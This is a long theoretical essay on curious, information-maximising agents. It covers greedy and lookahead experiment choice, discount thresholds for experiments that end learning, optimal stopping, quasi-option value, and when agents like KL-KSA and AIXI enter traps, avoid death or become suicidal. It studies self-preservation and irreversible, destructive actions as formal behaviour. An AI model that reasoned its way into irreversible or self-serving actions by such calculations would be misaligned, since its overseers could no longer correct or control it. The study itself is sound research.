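Greedy choice can fail badly when experiments complement each other. Suppose two boxes each contain a red or a green ball, with both colours equally likely. In world A the two colours match, and in world B they differ. The agent learns nothing about which world it is in from the first box it opens, because the colour probabilities are the same in both. If it started out considering the worlds equally likely, it then gains a full bit from the second box. A greedy agent would run any other experiment with a positive expected gain before opening a box, even one worth a thousandth of a bit (own calculation).

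An agent that plans two steps ahead opens both boxes, but it can fail on a similar puzzle with three boxes, where the worlds differ only in whether the number of red balls is odd or even. Opening only two boxes gives the agent no information about which world it is in, so it has to plan three steps ahead. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026), which studies systems that choose what kind of data to collect next, notes that the same problem arises however many steps ahead an agent plans.

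In one test, a policy that looked one step ahead reached a resolution of 0.726, while a policy that evaluated groups of measurements reached 0.850. A policy that had to spend its whole budget reached 0.786, because it sometimes completed an informative pair of measurements without planning to.

Complementarity can also be partial. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) considers a quantity that is the sum of two independent signals and some noise. The information from the two signals separately adds up to about 0.406, but together they provide 0.549. Seeing one signal makes the other more informative, because the other then accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation. A greedy agent would see some value in each signal but underestimate the value of collecting both.

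In many examples of this kind, the agent wants to answer a narrower question than which world it is in. Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016), in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, describe a doctor choosing the best treatment. Test results are independent given the patient's condition, but not given the best treatment, because several conditions can call for the same one. A policy that greedily reduces uncertainty about the treatment can then perform arbitrarily badly. Golovin and colleagues construct cases where such a policy's tests cost at least on the order of n/log n times as much as the best policy's, where n is the number of possible conditions.

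An information-gain maximiser that treats each possible condition as a separate world avoids this problem, because a test that reveals something about the condition is immediately valuable to it. It may run more tests than the doctor needs, since it also wants to distinguish conditions that have the same treatment. Complementarity can still arise, as in the box example, where the agent wants to know only which world it is in, but the colours of the balls are related differently in each world.

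Planning further ahead is not always a practical remedy. Golovin and Krause describe "treasure hunting" problems, in which groups of observations jointly encode the location of a prize. They show that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee near-optimal results on every problem that lacks adaptive submodularity. Their framework assumes that an experiment reveals part of a fixed state without changing it, so their guarantees do not cover an agent whose experiments alter its world, including one that can destroy its only chance to run another experiment.

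## When the agent runs an experiment that ends its learning

Suppose the agent has one final experiment, which yields b bits of information and after which the agent never learns anything again. The agent knows this in advance. It also has safe experiments, each of which takes one step, yields r bits and changes nothing else. Assume at first that the final experiment and the safe ones concern unrelated facts, so running one does not change what the agent would learn from another.

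*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives two ways to model such an ending. In the first, the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that no percept arrives. Without a percept, the agent cannot choose another action. In the second, the agent enters a death-state that it can never leave. The two models are equivalent for a reward-seeker if the death-state gives zero reward. An information-seeker gains no more information in either model, so the calculations here are the same for both.

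### The threshold rule

Let the agent discount geometrically by a factor γ, with a weight of 1 on the first step. If it runs k safe experiments and then the final one, its plan is worth

V(k) = r + γr + … + γ^(k−1) · r + γ^k · b

Write S for r/(1 − γ), the value of a safe supply that never ends. The first k safe experiments are worth S · (1 − γ^k), so

V(k) = S + γ^k · (b − S)

As k grows, γ^k shrinks towards zero. If b is larger than S, the second term is positive and every delay reduces it, so the agent should run the final experiment at once. If b is smaller than S, the second term is negative and every delay helps. The agent then runs all the safe experiments before the final one, and if the safe supply never ends, it never runs the final one at all. The final experiment therefore comes first exactly when

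b > r / (1 − γ)

This rule does not depend on the number of safe experiments. With a discount factor of 0.9 and safe experiments worth 1 bit each, the threshold is 10 bits. The agent runs a final experiment worth 12 bits first whether it has one safe experiment or a million, although with a million it gives up a million bits. If the final experiment is worth 8 bits, the agent runs it last in both cases. The threshold rises to 100 bits with a discount factor of 0.99 and to 1,000 bits with 0.999 (own calculation).

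If discounting represents a chance of interruption after every step, the agent expects to complete 1/(1 − γ) steps. The threshold is then the amount it would expect to learn by working safely until interrupted. The agent ends its own learning only if it would learn more than that from the final experiment.

This qualifies the finding by Orseau and colleagues that their agent avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. A discounting agent will deliberately enter a trap if it would learn more than the threshold by doing so, and will otherwise avoid it.

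### A known deadline

An undiscounted agent with T steps instead runs the final experiment on step T, provided that b is larger than r. If it runs k safe experiments and then the final one, it learns kr + b bits. Each extra safe experiment adds r bits without reducing what the agent learns from the final one, as long as one step remains for it. If the safe experiments run out sooner, the agent can run the final experiment on any remaining step.

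Suppose the experiment that ends learning yields b = 12 bits, each safe experiment yields r = 1 bit, and the deadline is ten steps. Running the 12-bit experiment last gives the agent 21 bits in total, compared with 12 if that experiment goes first. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 also expects to complete ten steps, but it runs the 12-bit experiment first. It doesn't know which step will be its last, so each step of waiting carries a 10% risk of losing the 12 bits. The expected loss is 1.2 bits per step, more than the 1 bit gained from a safe experiment (own calculation).

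A deadline can also make the agent run a final experiment that it would otherwise never run. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the final experiment yields 5 bits, and the agent has an endless supply of safe experiments that yield 1 bit each. The agent runs safe experiments forever if it has no deadline, but with a deadline of 20 steps it runs them for 19 steps and then runs the final experiment on the last, because 5 bits are more than 1 (own calculation).

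### Safe experiments that run down

With a finite information budget, a safe supply cannot go on yielding the same amount forever. Let the successive safe gains be s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, each no larger than the one before. After n safe experiments, the agent can run the final one now, for b bits, or run one more safe experiment first, for a total of s₍ₙ₊₁₎ + γb. Running the final experiment now is at least as good when

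b · (1 − γ) ≥ s₍ₙ₊₁₎

The left side is what the agent loses by postponing the final experiment by one step. This loss stays the same while the gains from safe experiments fall, so the agent keeps running safe experiments until the gain from the next one is smaller than this loss.

For example, an agent might have safe experiments worth 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ bits and so on, which add up to 2 bits, and a final experiment worth 1 bit, for a total of 3 bits. With a discount factor of 0.9, delaying the final experiment by one step lowers its value by 0.1 bits. The agent therefore runs the four safe experiments worth more than 0.1 bits, then the final one, and gives up the remaining 0.125 bits. With a factor of 0.99 it runs seven safe experiments and gives up 0.016 bits, and with a factor of 0.6 it runs two and gives up half a bit (own calculation).

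For the coin of unknown bias, the next toss is worth about 1/(2n) nats, where n is the number of tosses so far plus two for the prior. If the final experiment is worth 0.5 nats, the agent stops tossing when 1/(2n) falls to 0.5 · (1 − γ), which happens at n ≈ 1/(1 − γ) (own calculation).

| Discount factor | Cost of waiting one step, in nats | n when the agent stops | Tosses by then |
|---|---|---|---|
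| 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 100 | 98 |
| 0.999 | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 998 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, tossing the coin eight times and then running the final experiment is worth about 0.82 nats. Running the final experiment immediately is worth 0.50 nats, and tossing the coin forever is worth about 0.73 nats (own calculation).

The agent in the first row runs the final experiment early, after the eighth toss, when it could still learn more from the coin. An agent with unlimited time and no discount would have no reason to stop there. The coin and the final experiment are the same in all three rows, so the difference in timing comes entirely from the discount factor.

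### Why looking one step ahead is enough

The stopping condition compares running the final experiment now with running it one step later. It does not account for longer delays, which could be worthwhile even when a one-step delay is not. Optimal stopping theory, the study of when to end a process to get the best expected payoff, has a name for problems in which a longer delay is never worthwhile unless a one-step delay is.

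*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, takes its definition of a monotone problem from work by Chow and Robbins in 1961. A problem is monotone if, once stopping is at least as good as continuing for one more step, it remains so at every later stage, whatever happens in between. The agent's problem is monotone when the safe gains fall and b is fixed, because once the next safe gain is smaller than the loss from waiting, all the later ones are too.

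The chapter proves, by working backwards from the deadline, that the one-step rule is optimal for a monotone problem with a deadline. Suppose an agent following the rule would stop now, and therefore at every later stage too. One stage before the deadline, the agent can only stop or go on for one step. The rule compares these two options, so stopping is best. One stage earlier, going on would lead to a stage where the agent would stop, so the choice is again between stopping now and stopping one step later. The same argument applies at each earlier stage, back to the present.

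Without a deadline, the theorem also requires that the best value achievable by a deadline approach the best value with no deadline as the deadline moves later. In the chapter's example of what can go wrong, the payoff is 1/(n + 1) for stopping after n steps and 2 for never stopping. Each further step reduces the payoff for stopping, so the one-step rule stops immediately and gets 1 instead of 2.

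Discounting supplies the missing condition because it keeps the agent's total bounded and makes distant steps hardly affect it. Without discounting or a deadline, the rule can fail in the opposite way. If the safe gains are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the next gain is always positive, so the agent always postpones the final experiment and never collects b.

*Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026) states the theorem for both finite and infinite horizons. *The Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional Optimal Stopping* (2017) emphasizes that the same one-step rule is optimal for every horizon, whereas in most stopping problems with a deadline, the best stopping point depends on the time left. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and a deadline of 1,000 steps therefore still leaves the coin after about eight tosses. The deadline matters only if it arrives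 before the safe gains have fallen far enough for the agent to leave.

One of the chapter's examples has almost the same structure as the agent's problem. A proofreader pays a fixed cost for each reading of a text and for each misprint left at the end. If each reading is expected to find fewer misprints than the last, the proofreader should stop when the next reading would cost at least as much as the misprints it is expected to find. Suppose the text has 100 misprints on average, each reading catches half of those left, and a reading costs as much as five missed misprints. Successive readings are then expected to find 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 misprints, so the proofreader should stop after four (own calculation). In the curious agent's problem, b · (1 − γ) takes the place of the cost of another reading.

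The coin is only approximately monotone, because a surprising result can raise the value of the next toss. With counts of 100 heads and 1 tail, the next toss is worth 0.00419 nats. If it lands tails, the toss after that is worth 0.00450 nats (own calculation). An agent that loses an amount between these two values by waiting would prefer to stop before the surprise but continue after it.

The effect is small, and the 1/(2n) bound by Sun and colleagues holds whatever the results. Once the loss from waiting reaches 1/(2n), another toss can't be worthwhile, so stopping is optimal. Before then, continuing is optimal whenever the one-step comparison favours it. These two rules determine the whole policy for a discount factor of 0.9 and a final experiment worth 0.5 nats. The agent tosses the coin seven times if every toss lands the same way and eight times otherwise (own calculation).

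If the gains from safe experiments rise over time, an agent that looks only one step ahead can choose badly, as it did with the walk to the far site, but here it cannot correct the mistake later. Suppose an instrument takes three steps to build and yields 5 bits on the fourth, while the final experiment yields 1 bit. With a discount factor of 0.9, building and using the instrument before running the final experiment is worth 4.3 bits, but an agent that looks only one step ahead runs the final experiment immediately and gets 1 bit (own calculation).

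The final experiment can also improve with preparation. *Applications*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes a problem that Dubins and Teicher studied in 1967. A person accumulates returns, collects the total on stopping, and discounts the future by a factor β. If the returns are always positive, it is best to stop once the total reaches β/(1 − β) times the average return. The textbook also applies this to a burglar who loses everything if caught, where β is the chance of getting away with each burglary.

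The formula applies to an agent that can prepare its final experiment. Suppose each step of preparation teaches the agent nothing but adds 1 bit to what it learns from the final experiment. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 then prepares for nine steps, and one with a factor of 0.99 prepares for 99 (own calculation).

### When safe experiments teach the same facts

The final experiment yields less if safe experiments reveal some of the same facts. Let c, the overlap between the final experiment and one safe experiment, be the number of bits by which the safe one reduces the final experiment's yield. The final experiment's result would also reduce the safe one's yield by c bits, because the expected gains add up to the same total in either order.

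After one safe experiment, the final one is worth b − c. Running it now is better than running it one step later when

b · (1 − γ) > r − γc

Overlap makes the right side smaller. The final experiment would give the agent some of the same information as the safe one, so the agent gains less by waiting.

Suppose the agent wants to know an eight-digit binary number, with every number equally likely. Each safe experiment reveals one digit, and the final experiment reveals all eight. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent using the simple threshold of 10 bits would run the final experiment last, because it is worth only 8. But running one safe experiment first is worth 1 + 0.9 · 7 = 7.3 bits, less than the 8 available immediately. Any agent that discounts at all runs the final experiment first. It loses nothing by ending its learning there, because it would have nothing left to learn from the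 safe experiments (own calculation).

If the final experiment reveals only three of the eight digits, an undiscounted agent with at least eight steps does not need it. A discounting agent can still use it to save time. With a factor of 0.9, the best plan is to read the other five digits safely and then run the final experiment for the last three, which is worth 5.87 bits. Reading all eight digits safely is worth 5.70 bits, and running the final experiment first is worth 3 (own calculation). The agent chooses safe experiments that don't overlap with the final one, so b stays at 3 bits until only those three digits are left to learn.

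The one-step comparison can give the wrong answer when experiments partly overlap. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and there are twelve safe experiments worth 1 bit each. Each one reduces the value of a final experiment, initially 6 bits, by half a bit.

| Safe experiments before the final one | Value of the plan, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 5.95 |
| 3 | 5.99 |
| 4 | 6.06 |
| 12 | 7.18 |

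In the last row, the safe experiments have revealed everything the final one could. An agent that considered delays of at most three steps would run the final experiment immediately, although the best plan is never to run it (own calculation). The problem is not monotone because the agent loses less by waiting as b shrinks.

The overlap is negative when a safe experiment and the final one complement each other, like the two boxes of coloured balls. The agent then has an extra reason to run the safe one first.

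### Does a finite budget make the agent hurry?

The worry that a finite budget leads to early, aggressive and irreversible probing can be written as an argument:

1. The agent wants only information, and its world holds a limited amount.
2. Each experiment uses up some of that information, so later experiments yield less.
3. When a supply shrinks as the agent uses it, the agent does better to use it early.
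4. The experiments that yield most at once are often aggressive or irreversible.
5. The agent therefore runs irreversible experiments early.

The first premise is true if the prior has finite entropy. The second is true on average for an experiment that the agent repeats under the same conditions. The fourth depends on the world, since the theory does not imply that destructive experiments are more informative than safe ones.

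The example of the three switches showed that the third premise fails. The supply shrinks only as the agent learns part of it, and waiting does not use up the rest. Since an irreversible experiment can make part of the supply impossible to learn, an agent that wants as much of it as possible has a reason to leave that experiment until last.

Discounting can change when an agent runs the final experiment. Suppose there are seven safe experiments worth 1 bit each and a final experiment worth 5 bits, for a budget of 12 bits. An undiscounted agent with at least eight steps runs the final experiment last and learns all 12 bits. So does an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, whose threshold is 10 bits. An agent with a factor of 0.7 has a threshold of 3.3 bits, so it runs the final experiment first and gives up 7 bits. Now suppose there are a million safe experiments and the undiscounted agent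 has time to run them all. The budget is over 80,000 times larger, but all three agents make the same choices. Multiplying every yield by ten also leaves their choices unchanged (own calculation).

A small budget can prevent front-loading because it limits b. Suppose each safe experiment yields 1 bit that the final experiment would not provide. With a budget of 3 bits, the final experiment can yield at most 2, so only an agent with a discount factor below 0.5 would run it first. With a budget of 101 bits, it can yield 100, and any agent with a discount factor below 0.99 might run it first (own calculation).

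The second premise has some effect on when the agent runs the final experiment. If every toss of the coin were worth as much as the first, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would toss it forever and never run the final experiment. Because the gains decline, the agent runs it after about eight tosses, when it has already made the most valuable ones.

The conclusion can still be true if something other than a finite budget gives the agent a reason to hurry. By the threshold rule, a discounting agent will run an experiment that ends its learning if the one-off yield is large enough. An expected interruption lowers the threshold. If the chance of interruption rises from 1% to 10% per step, the threshold falls from the information in 100 safe experiments to the information in 10.

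Slow safe tests lower it further. If each takes d steps and yields r only at the end, the threshold becomes

γ^(d−1) · r / (1 − γ^d)

With a discount factor of 0.9 and safe tests that each yield 1 bit (r = 1), the threshold is 10 bits if each test takes one step, 1.6 bits if it takes five and 0.6 bits if it takes ten. The agent therefore runs a learning-ending experiment worth 2 bits last when safe tests take one step, and first when they take five (own calculation).

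Perishable information can make an agent hurry even if it has unlimited time and does not discount. Suppose a probe can crash into a passing comet now or never, and otherwise has N safe experiments worth r bits each. It should crash if the b bits from the crash exceed Nr. In this case, a larger safe supply makes the agent less willing to run the final experiment. If the comet stays within reach for several steps, the probe should run safe experiments on all but the last of those steps before it decides. If the safe information will disappear instead, the agent has a reason to collect it first and delay the final experiment (own calculation).

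### Quasi-option value

Economists studying irreversible decisions have mostly found reasons for delay. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and work by Claude Henry introduced what economists now call quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

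*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) sets out the idea in a two-period model. A planner can develop a piece of land now or later but can never undo the development. Suppose developing now brings a sure benefit of 1 in the first period. In the second period, developed land is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8, and undeveloped land is worth nothing.

Developing now is worth 1 plus the average of 10 and −8, or 2. A planner who waits but expects to learn nothing will develop in the second period for an average of 1, so developing now looks better. If the planner will know the land's value before the second period, waiting is worth 5, because the planner develops for 10 half the time and otherwise leaves the land alone. The quasi-option value is the difference between the value of waiting with the information and without it, which is 4 (own calculation from their formulas). *Information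 and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes this from the value of information in the decision as a whole, which is 3 here because information raises the value of the best plan from 2 to 5.

An irreversible action can still be the best choice after accounting for quasi-option value. If the certain benefit of developing now were 5 instead of 1, immediate development would be worth 6 and would be the better choice. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's point that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action but does not by itself rule it out.

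The result also depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann call learning independent when information arrives without development, for example from biological research on the medicinal properties of native plants. They call it dependent when only development can provide the information, as when an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore structure holds commercial quantities of oil. They agree with earlier work by Freeman and by Miller and Lad that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but they consider independent learning more relevant to many environmental decisions.

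A curious agent's final experiment is an extreme case of dependent learning, because the agent can get the b bits only by taking the irreversible act. The safe experiments provide independent learning. The planner values information only if it might change the decision about the land. The curious agent values information whether or not it affects a later choice, so a safe experiment about an unrelated fact gives it, unlike the planner, a reason to wait.

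When b and r are fixed and known in advance, the agent's quasi-option value is zero. No result would change its plan, so it could write out its whole schedule at the start. It delays the final experiment only to collect the safe gains.

A quasi-option value appears if the agent is unsure how much it will learn from the final experiment. Suppose a sample is equally likely to be intact or spoiled. The final experiment yields 1 bit by revealing the sample's condition, and another 8 bits if the sample is intact. A safe inspection also reveals the condition. Other safe experiments yield 0.3 bits per step forever, which is worth 3 bits to an agent with a discount factor of 0.9.

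Running the final experiment at once is worth 1 + 0.5 · 8 = 5 bits. Inspecting the sample first is worth 4.6 bits if the agent has to run the final experiment regardless, and 5.95 bits if it can continue with its safe experiments instead when the sample is spoiled. The 1.35-bit difference between these two plans is the agent's quasi-option value, and it is enough to make the agent inspect first (own calculation).

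*Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) models option values that come from uncertainty about future preferences, and finds that under certain conditions they are equivalent to a lower discount rate on future benefits. A lower discount rate delays a curious agent's final experiment, because it moves γ closer to 1 and raises the threshold r/(1 − γ).

The case for an irreversible act also depends on how much of it the agent needs to carry out. Fisher and Hanemann point out that Freeman's model assumes any development, however little, reveals everything. If that is true, a planner can develop a small part of the land and preserve the rest. Similarly, the chemist with a single mineral sample could dissolve a small chip and keep the rest.

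## Experiments that may or may not be fatal

So far the agent has known in advance which experiment would end its learning. In an unfamiliar world it often won't know, and the only way to find out may be to run the experiment.

An agent faces a closed door. With probability p, the room behind it is a trap where the agent can never learn anything more. Otherwise, the room is empty and the agent can walk out again. Opening the door takes one step and reveals whether there is a trap. The agent can also learn r bits per step forever from safe experiments about unrelated facts.

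### The condition for opening the door

The agent's uncertainty about the door is the binary entropy of p:

H(p) = p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p))

Assume at first that the agent can tell from inside that it is in a trap. It then expects to gain H(p) bits by opening the door. If it survives, which has probability 1 − p, it returns to its safe experiments on the next step. Opening the door is therefore worth

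H(p) + (1 − p) · γ · r/(1 − γ)

Staying away is worth r/(1 − γ), so the agent opens the door when

H(p) > r · (1 − γ(1 − p)) / (1 − γ)

The right side equals r + p · γr/(1 − γ). The first term is the yield of the safe experiment that the agent skips to open the door, and the second is the discounted yield of all later safe experiments, multiplied by the chance p of losing them. As long as the safe yield stays constant, the agent opens the door at once or never, as with a final experiment that it knows to be fatal.

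The table gives the largest safe yield, in bits per step, at which the agent still opens the door (own calculation).

| Chance of a trap | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.074 | 0.041 | 0.0074 |
| 10% | 0.247 | 0.043 | 0.0046 |
| 50% | 0.182 | 0.020 | 0.0020 |
| 90% | 0.052 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent accepts a 50% chance of a trap only if it would need at least 5.5 steps of safe work to learn as much as it would from the door. With a factor of 0.99, the minimum is 50.5 steps.

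The agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is more willing to open a door with a 10% chance of a trap than one with a 1% chance. It is almost sure that the 1% door is harmless, so it would learn only 0.08 bits by opening it and still lose a step of safe work. If the agent is certain that a door leads to a trap, H(p) is zero and it never opens that door as long as it can learn anything elsewhere.

### How long the caution lasts

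Safe experiments usually yield less as the agent repeats them. Let s be the gain from the next safe experiment. Comparing opening the door now with opening it one step later gives the same condition as before, with s in place of r, because the later safe gains appear in both plans, multiplied by the same chance of survival, and cancel out. If the safe gains only fall, the agent opens the door as soon as the next gain drops below the figure in the table (own calculation).

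Suppose the safe experiment is tossing the coin of unknown bias, and the door has an even chance of hiding a trap. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 tosses the coin twice and then opens the door. With a factor of 0.99 it tosses the coin about 34 times first, and with 0.999 about 360 times (own calculation). The longer horizon delays the gamble, but all three agents eventually open the door.

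A deadline has a similar effect. An undiscounted agent gains p · r bits in expectation for each step it postpones opening the door, so it waits until the last step, when a trap can no longer prevent any later learning. If the safe yield is 0.1 bits, it will then open even a door it considers 98% likely to hide a trap, because it expects to learn 0.14 bits by opening it (own calculation).

Once safe learning has run out, the agent may face several doubtful doors. Suppose there are four, with chances of a trap of 1%, 10%, 50% and 90%, and the agent's beliefs about them are independent. Comparing two neighbouring doors in the schedule shows that the agent does best to open them in descending order of

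H(p) / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Each column of the table ranks the doors in this order. With a discount factor of 0.999, the agent starts with the safest door and ends with the most dangerous one. With a factor of 0.9, it opens the 10% door first, then the 50% door, then the 1% door. An undiscounted agent expects to learn 1.65 of the 2.02 bits available if it goes from the safest door to the most dangerous, and 0.60 bits if it goes in reverse. Its chance of surviving all four doors is 4.5% in any order (own calculation).

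If the agent can inspect a door without entering, the inspection yields the same H(p) bits with no danger, so the only reason to enter instead is to save time. With an even chance of a trap, a safe yield of 0.1 bits per step and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent inspects the door if that takes at most three steps, and otherwise walks in. With a discount factor of 0.99, it inspects if that takes at most nine steps, and otherwise leaves the door alone (own calculation).

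A longer horizon doesn't always make the agent more cautious, though. The room behind the door may hold new experiments. If a harmless room raises the agent's yield from r to r′ bits per step for good, the agent opens the door when

H(p) + (1 − p) · γr′/(1 − γ) > r/(1 − γ)

Suppose the chance p of a trap is 10%, and a harmless room would raise the yield from r = 1 bit per step to r′ = 1.2. An agent with a discount factor γ of 0.8 doesn't open the door, because it expects 4.79 bits from opening it and 5 from its safe experiments. An agent with a factor above about 0.87 does open it. A longer future increases both the information lost to a trap and the information gained from new experiments. As γ approaches 1, only the long-run yield matters and the condition for opening the door becomes (1 − p) · r′ > r. A very patient agent therefore accepts an even chance of a trap if a harmless room would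 more than double its yield (own calculation).

### The claim that the agent avoids traps

Orseau and colleagues call their information-gain maximiser KL-KSA. In the abstract of their 2013 paper, they write that it "avoids taking actions leading to inescapable traps", with no condition on the horizon or the agent's prior beliefs. The abstract also mentions toy experiments in which the agent behaved as expected, but does not link any of them to traps.

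The agent's definition limits the claim. In Leike's restatement, the value of a policy is the expected information up to a final step m, weighted by the agent's current beliefs. An action that the agent knows leads into a trap, and that teaches it nothing on the way, has zero value, so the agent avoids it at any horizon as long as some other action is informative.

When the agent is unsure, the door's value includes H(p), and the horizon and the safe yield determine whether that is enough for the agent to open it. If the agent assigns zero probability to the door hiding a trap, it has no reason to avoid the door. Therefore, if the claim covers traps the agent does not yet know about, it cannot hold for every prior and every horizon.

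A finite information budget also means the agent cannot avoid a doubtful door forever. Suppose the agent maximises its information gain over an unlimited future, with or without geometric discounting. Because the total is finite, the information it still expects to collect falls towards zero as it ages. But as long as the door is available and the agent doesn't know whether it is fatal, the agent could gain H(p) bits by opening it, so the value of its best plan cannot fall below H(p). The agent must therefore eventually open the door, unless other evidence settles the question or it falls into another trap first (own calculation). A reward-seeker that is guaranteed to become optimal in every world also has to try everything.

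This fits another result from the same paper, that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. That result does not require the agent to stay alive to explore, because every action inside a complete trap has the same consequence, which the agent can predict.

### When the percepts stop

The calculation so far assumed that the agent finds out when it has entered a trap. For example, the screen might go dark and stay dark, and the agent would conclude that the door was dangerous. But if the agent is destroyed, it receives no percept and can't learn that the door was dangerous.

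In the second case the agent's world is a semimeasure, a rule whose percept probabilities may add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Martin, Everitt and Hutter, proves that a reward-seeker behaves the same way with a death-state instead. The proof assigns the missing probability to one extra percept, which repeats forever once it appears and always brings zero reward. This leaves every policy's value unchanged, so the agent does not need an explicit concept of death to avoid dying.

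The equivalence does not hold for a curious agent that is unsure about the danger, because the extra percept is informative. H(p) has two parts. The part (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p)) comes from surviving and learning that the door was harmless. The part p · log₂(1/p) comes from finding oneself in the trap, and it disappears if the percepts stop. The table gives the largest safe yield at which an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 opens the door in each case (own calculation).

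| Chance of a trap | Dull percepts continue | Percepts stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.074 | 0.013 |
| 10% | 0.247 | 0.072 |
| 50% | 0.182 | 0.091 |
| 90% | 0.052 | 0.037 |

An agent that cannot observe its own death is more cautious at every level of danger than one that can, and the difference is greatest for small dangers. Suppose a path either kills 10% of those who take it or is safe, and the agent considers both equally likely. One trip is worth 0.052 bits to an agent that would notice its own death but only 0.0019 bits to one that would not, because surviving once is weak evidence that the path is safe (own calculation).

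The two definitions of information gain agree on average when percepts always arrive, but they can differ when the probabilities add up to less than 1. For the door with a 10% chance of a trap, the expected gain is 0.42 bits by the entropy definition and 0.14 bits by the KL definition. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a safe yield of 0.1 bits per step, the agent opens the door under the first definition and stays away under the second (own calculation). Leike avoids the problem by assuming that the mixture's probabilities always add up to 1.

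### An agent that mistakes survival for knowledge

The entropy-seeking agent, which scores each percept by how improbable it was, goes wrong more seriously. Leike and Hutter constructed an example with two equally likely worlds and an agent that plans only one step ahead. Leike's thesis gives it with these numbers:

- Action α produces a percept with probability 0.1, and otherwise the world ends. The percept is 0 in one world and 1 in the other, so it identifies the world.
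- Action β produces the percept 0 with probability 0.5 in both worlds, and otherwise the world ends. It teaches the agent nothing about which world it is in.

Under the mixture, each of the two percepts that can follow α has probability 0.05. The entropy-seeking value of α is 2 · 0.05 · log₂(1/0.05), or 0.432 bits, and that of β is 0.5 · log₂(1/0.5), or 0.5 bits, so the entropy-seeking agent chooses β, the uninformative action. An agent that maximises information gain, defined by KL divergence, expects 0.1 bits from α and none from β, so it chooses α (own calculation).

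The entropy-seeker prefers β because it counts its own survival as a surprise. Suppose an action has a known survival probability q and always produces the same percept when the agent survives. Its entropy-seeking value is q · log₂(1/q), which is largest when q is about 0.37. An agent that looks one step ahead would therefore prefer a 63% chance of death. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the chance to repeat the action for as long as it lives, it would prefer a 32% chance of death per step. An information-gain maximiser gains nothing in either case because it already knows the odds (own calculation).

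Solomonoff normalisation, which rescales the mixture's probabilities so that they add up to 1, corrects the entropy-seeker's choice in Leike's example by making action α worth 1 bit and β worth zero. But the rescaled mixture assigns death zero probability, so an agent that planned further ahead would ignore the 90% chance that α ends its world (own calculation).

### The value of being dead

When the world ends, the agent gets zero reward from then on, so whether a reward-seeking agent tries to stay alive depends on the sign of its rewards. Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove this for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Subtracting the same amount from every reward can therefore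 make a self-preserving agent suicidal, although this wouldn't change the agent's behavior in a world that never ends.

Expected information gain is never negative, so an information-gain maximiser favours self-preservation by default. An energy penalty could change that. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.1 bits per step. Once safe experiments yield less than this and nothing better is in prospect, every further step has a negative value, and the agent does better if its percepts end altogether. Falling into a trap with uninformative percepts would not help, because the penalty continues there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted penalties from then on total 1 bit (own calculation).

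### What survivors believe

Martin, Everitt and Hutter examine how AIXI, the ideal reward-seeker, updates its beliefs when it can't observe its own death. They compare a risky world with its normalised counterpart, which makes the same predictions except that nothing in it is fatal. Each time the agent survives a risk, its belief in the risky world falls relative to its belief in the safe one. No percept can reverse this, because only the agent's death would favour the risky world.

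An agent that starts out thinking the path is equally likely to be safe or to kill 10% of those who take it will put the probability of the dangerous version at 26% after ten safe trips and 0.5% after fifty (own calculation). The paper proves that, with AIXI's prior, the agent's estimate of its chance of dying on the course of action it actually follows goes to zero, even if the true chance does not.

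The paper calls this counterintuitive, but the agent has not reasoned badly. If half of all such paths are dangerous, then 26% of the agents that survive ten trips are on a dangerous one. The survivors on dangerous paths are overconfident, but there are few of them, because only 35% of the agents on a dangerous path survive ten trips and 0.5% survive fifty (own calculation).

The agent draws no such conclusion about risks it never takes. In the paper's example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gathers evidence about the cliff and may go on believing that the jump would be fatal. A reward-seeker can leave that uncertainty unresolved for as long as the safe action yields reward. An information-gain maximiser has only that uncertainty left to resolve, and it jumps once its safe experiments yield little enough information.

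### Whether missing probability means death

All of this treats a shortfall in the mixture's probabilities as a real chance of dying. But in the universal prior, the shortfall arises because some programs on the agent's list of worlds get stuck and never produce another percept, and no general procedure can identify and remove them all.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two ways to interpret the missing probability. If each program is a literal hypothesis about the world, a stuck program describes a world that ends. Alternatively, a stuck program is a defective predictor, and the missing probability belongs to futures it makes no prediction about. On that view, the semimeasure represents a set of ordinary probability distributions, each dividing the missing probability differently among the possible futures. The paper reports no known strong argument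 that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death.

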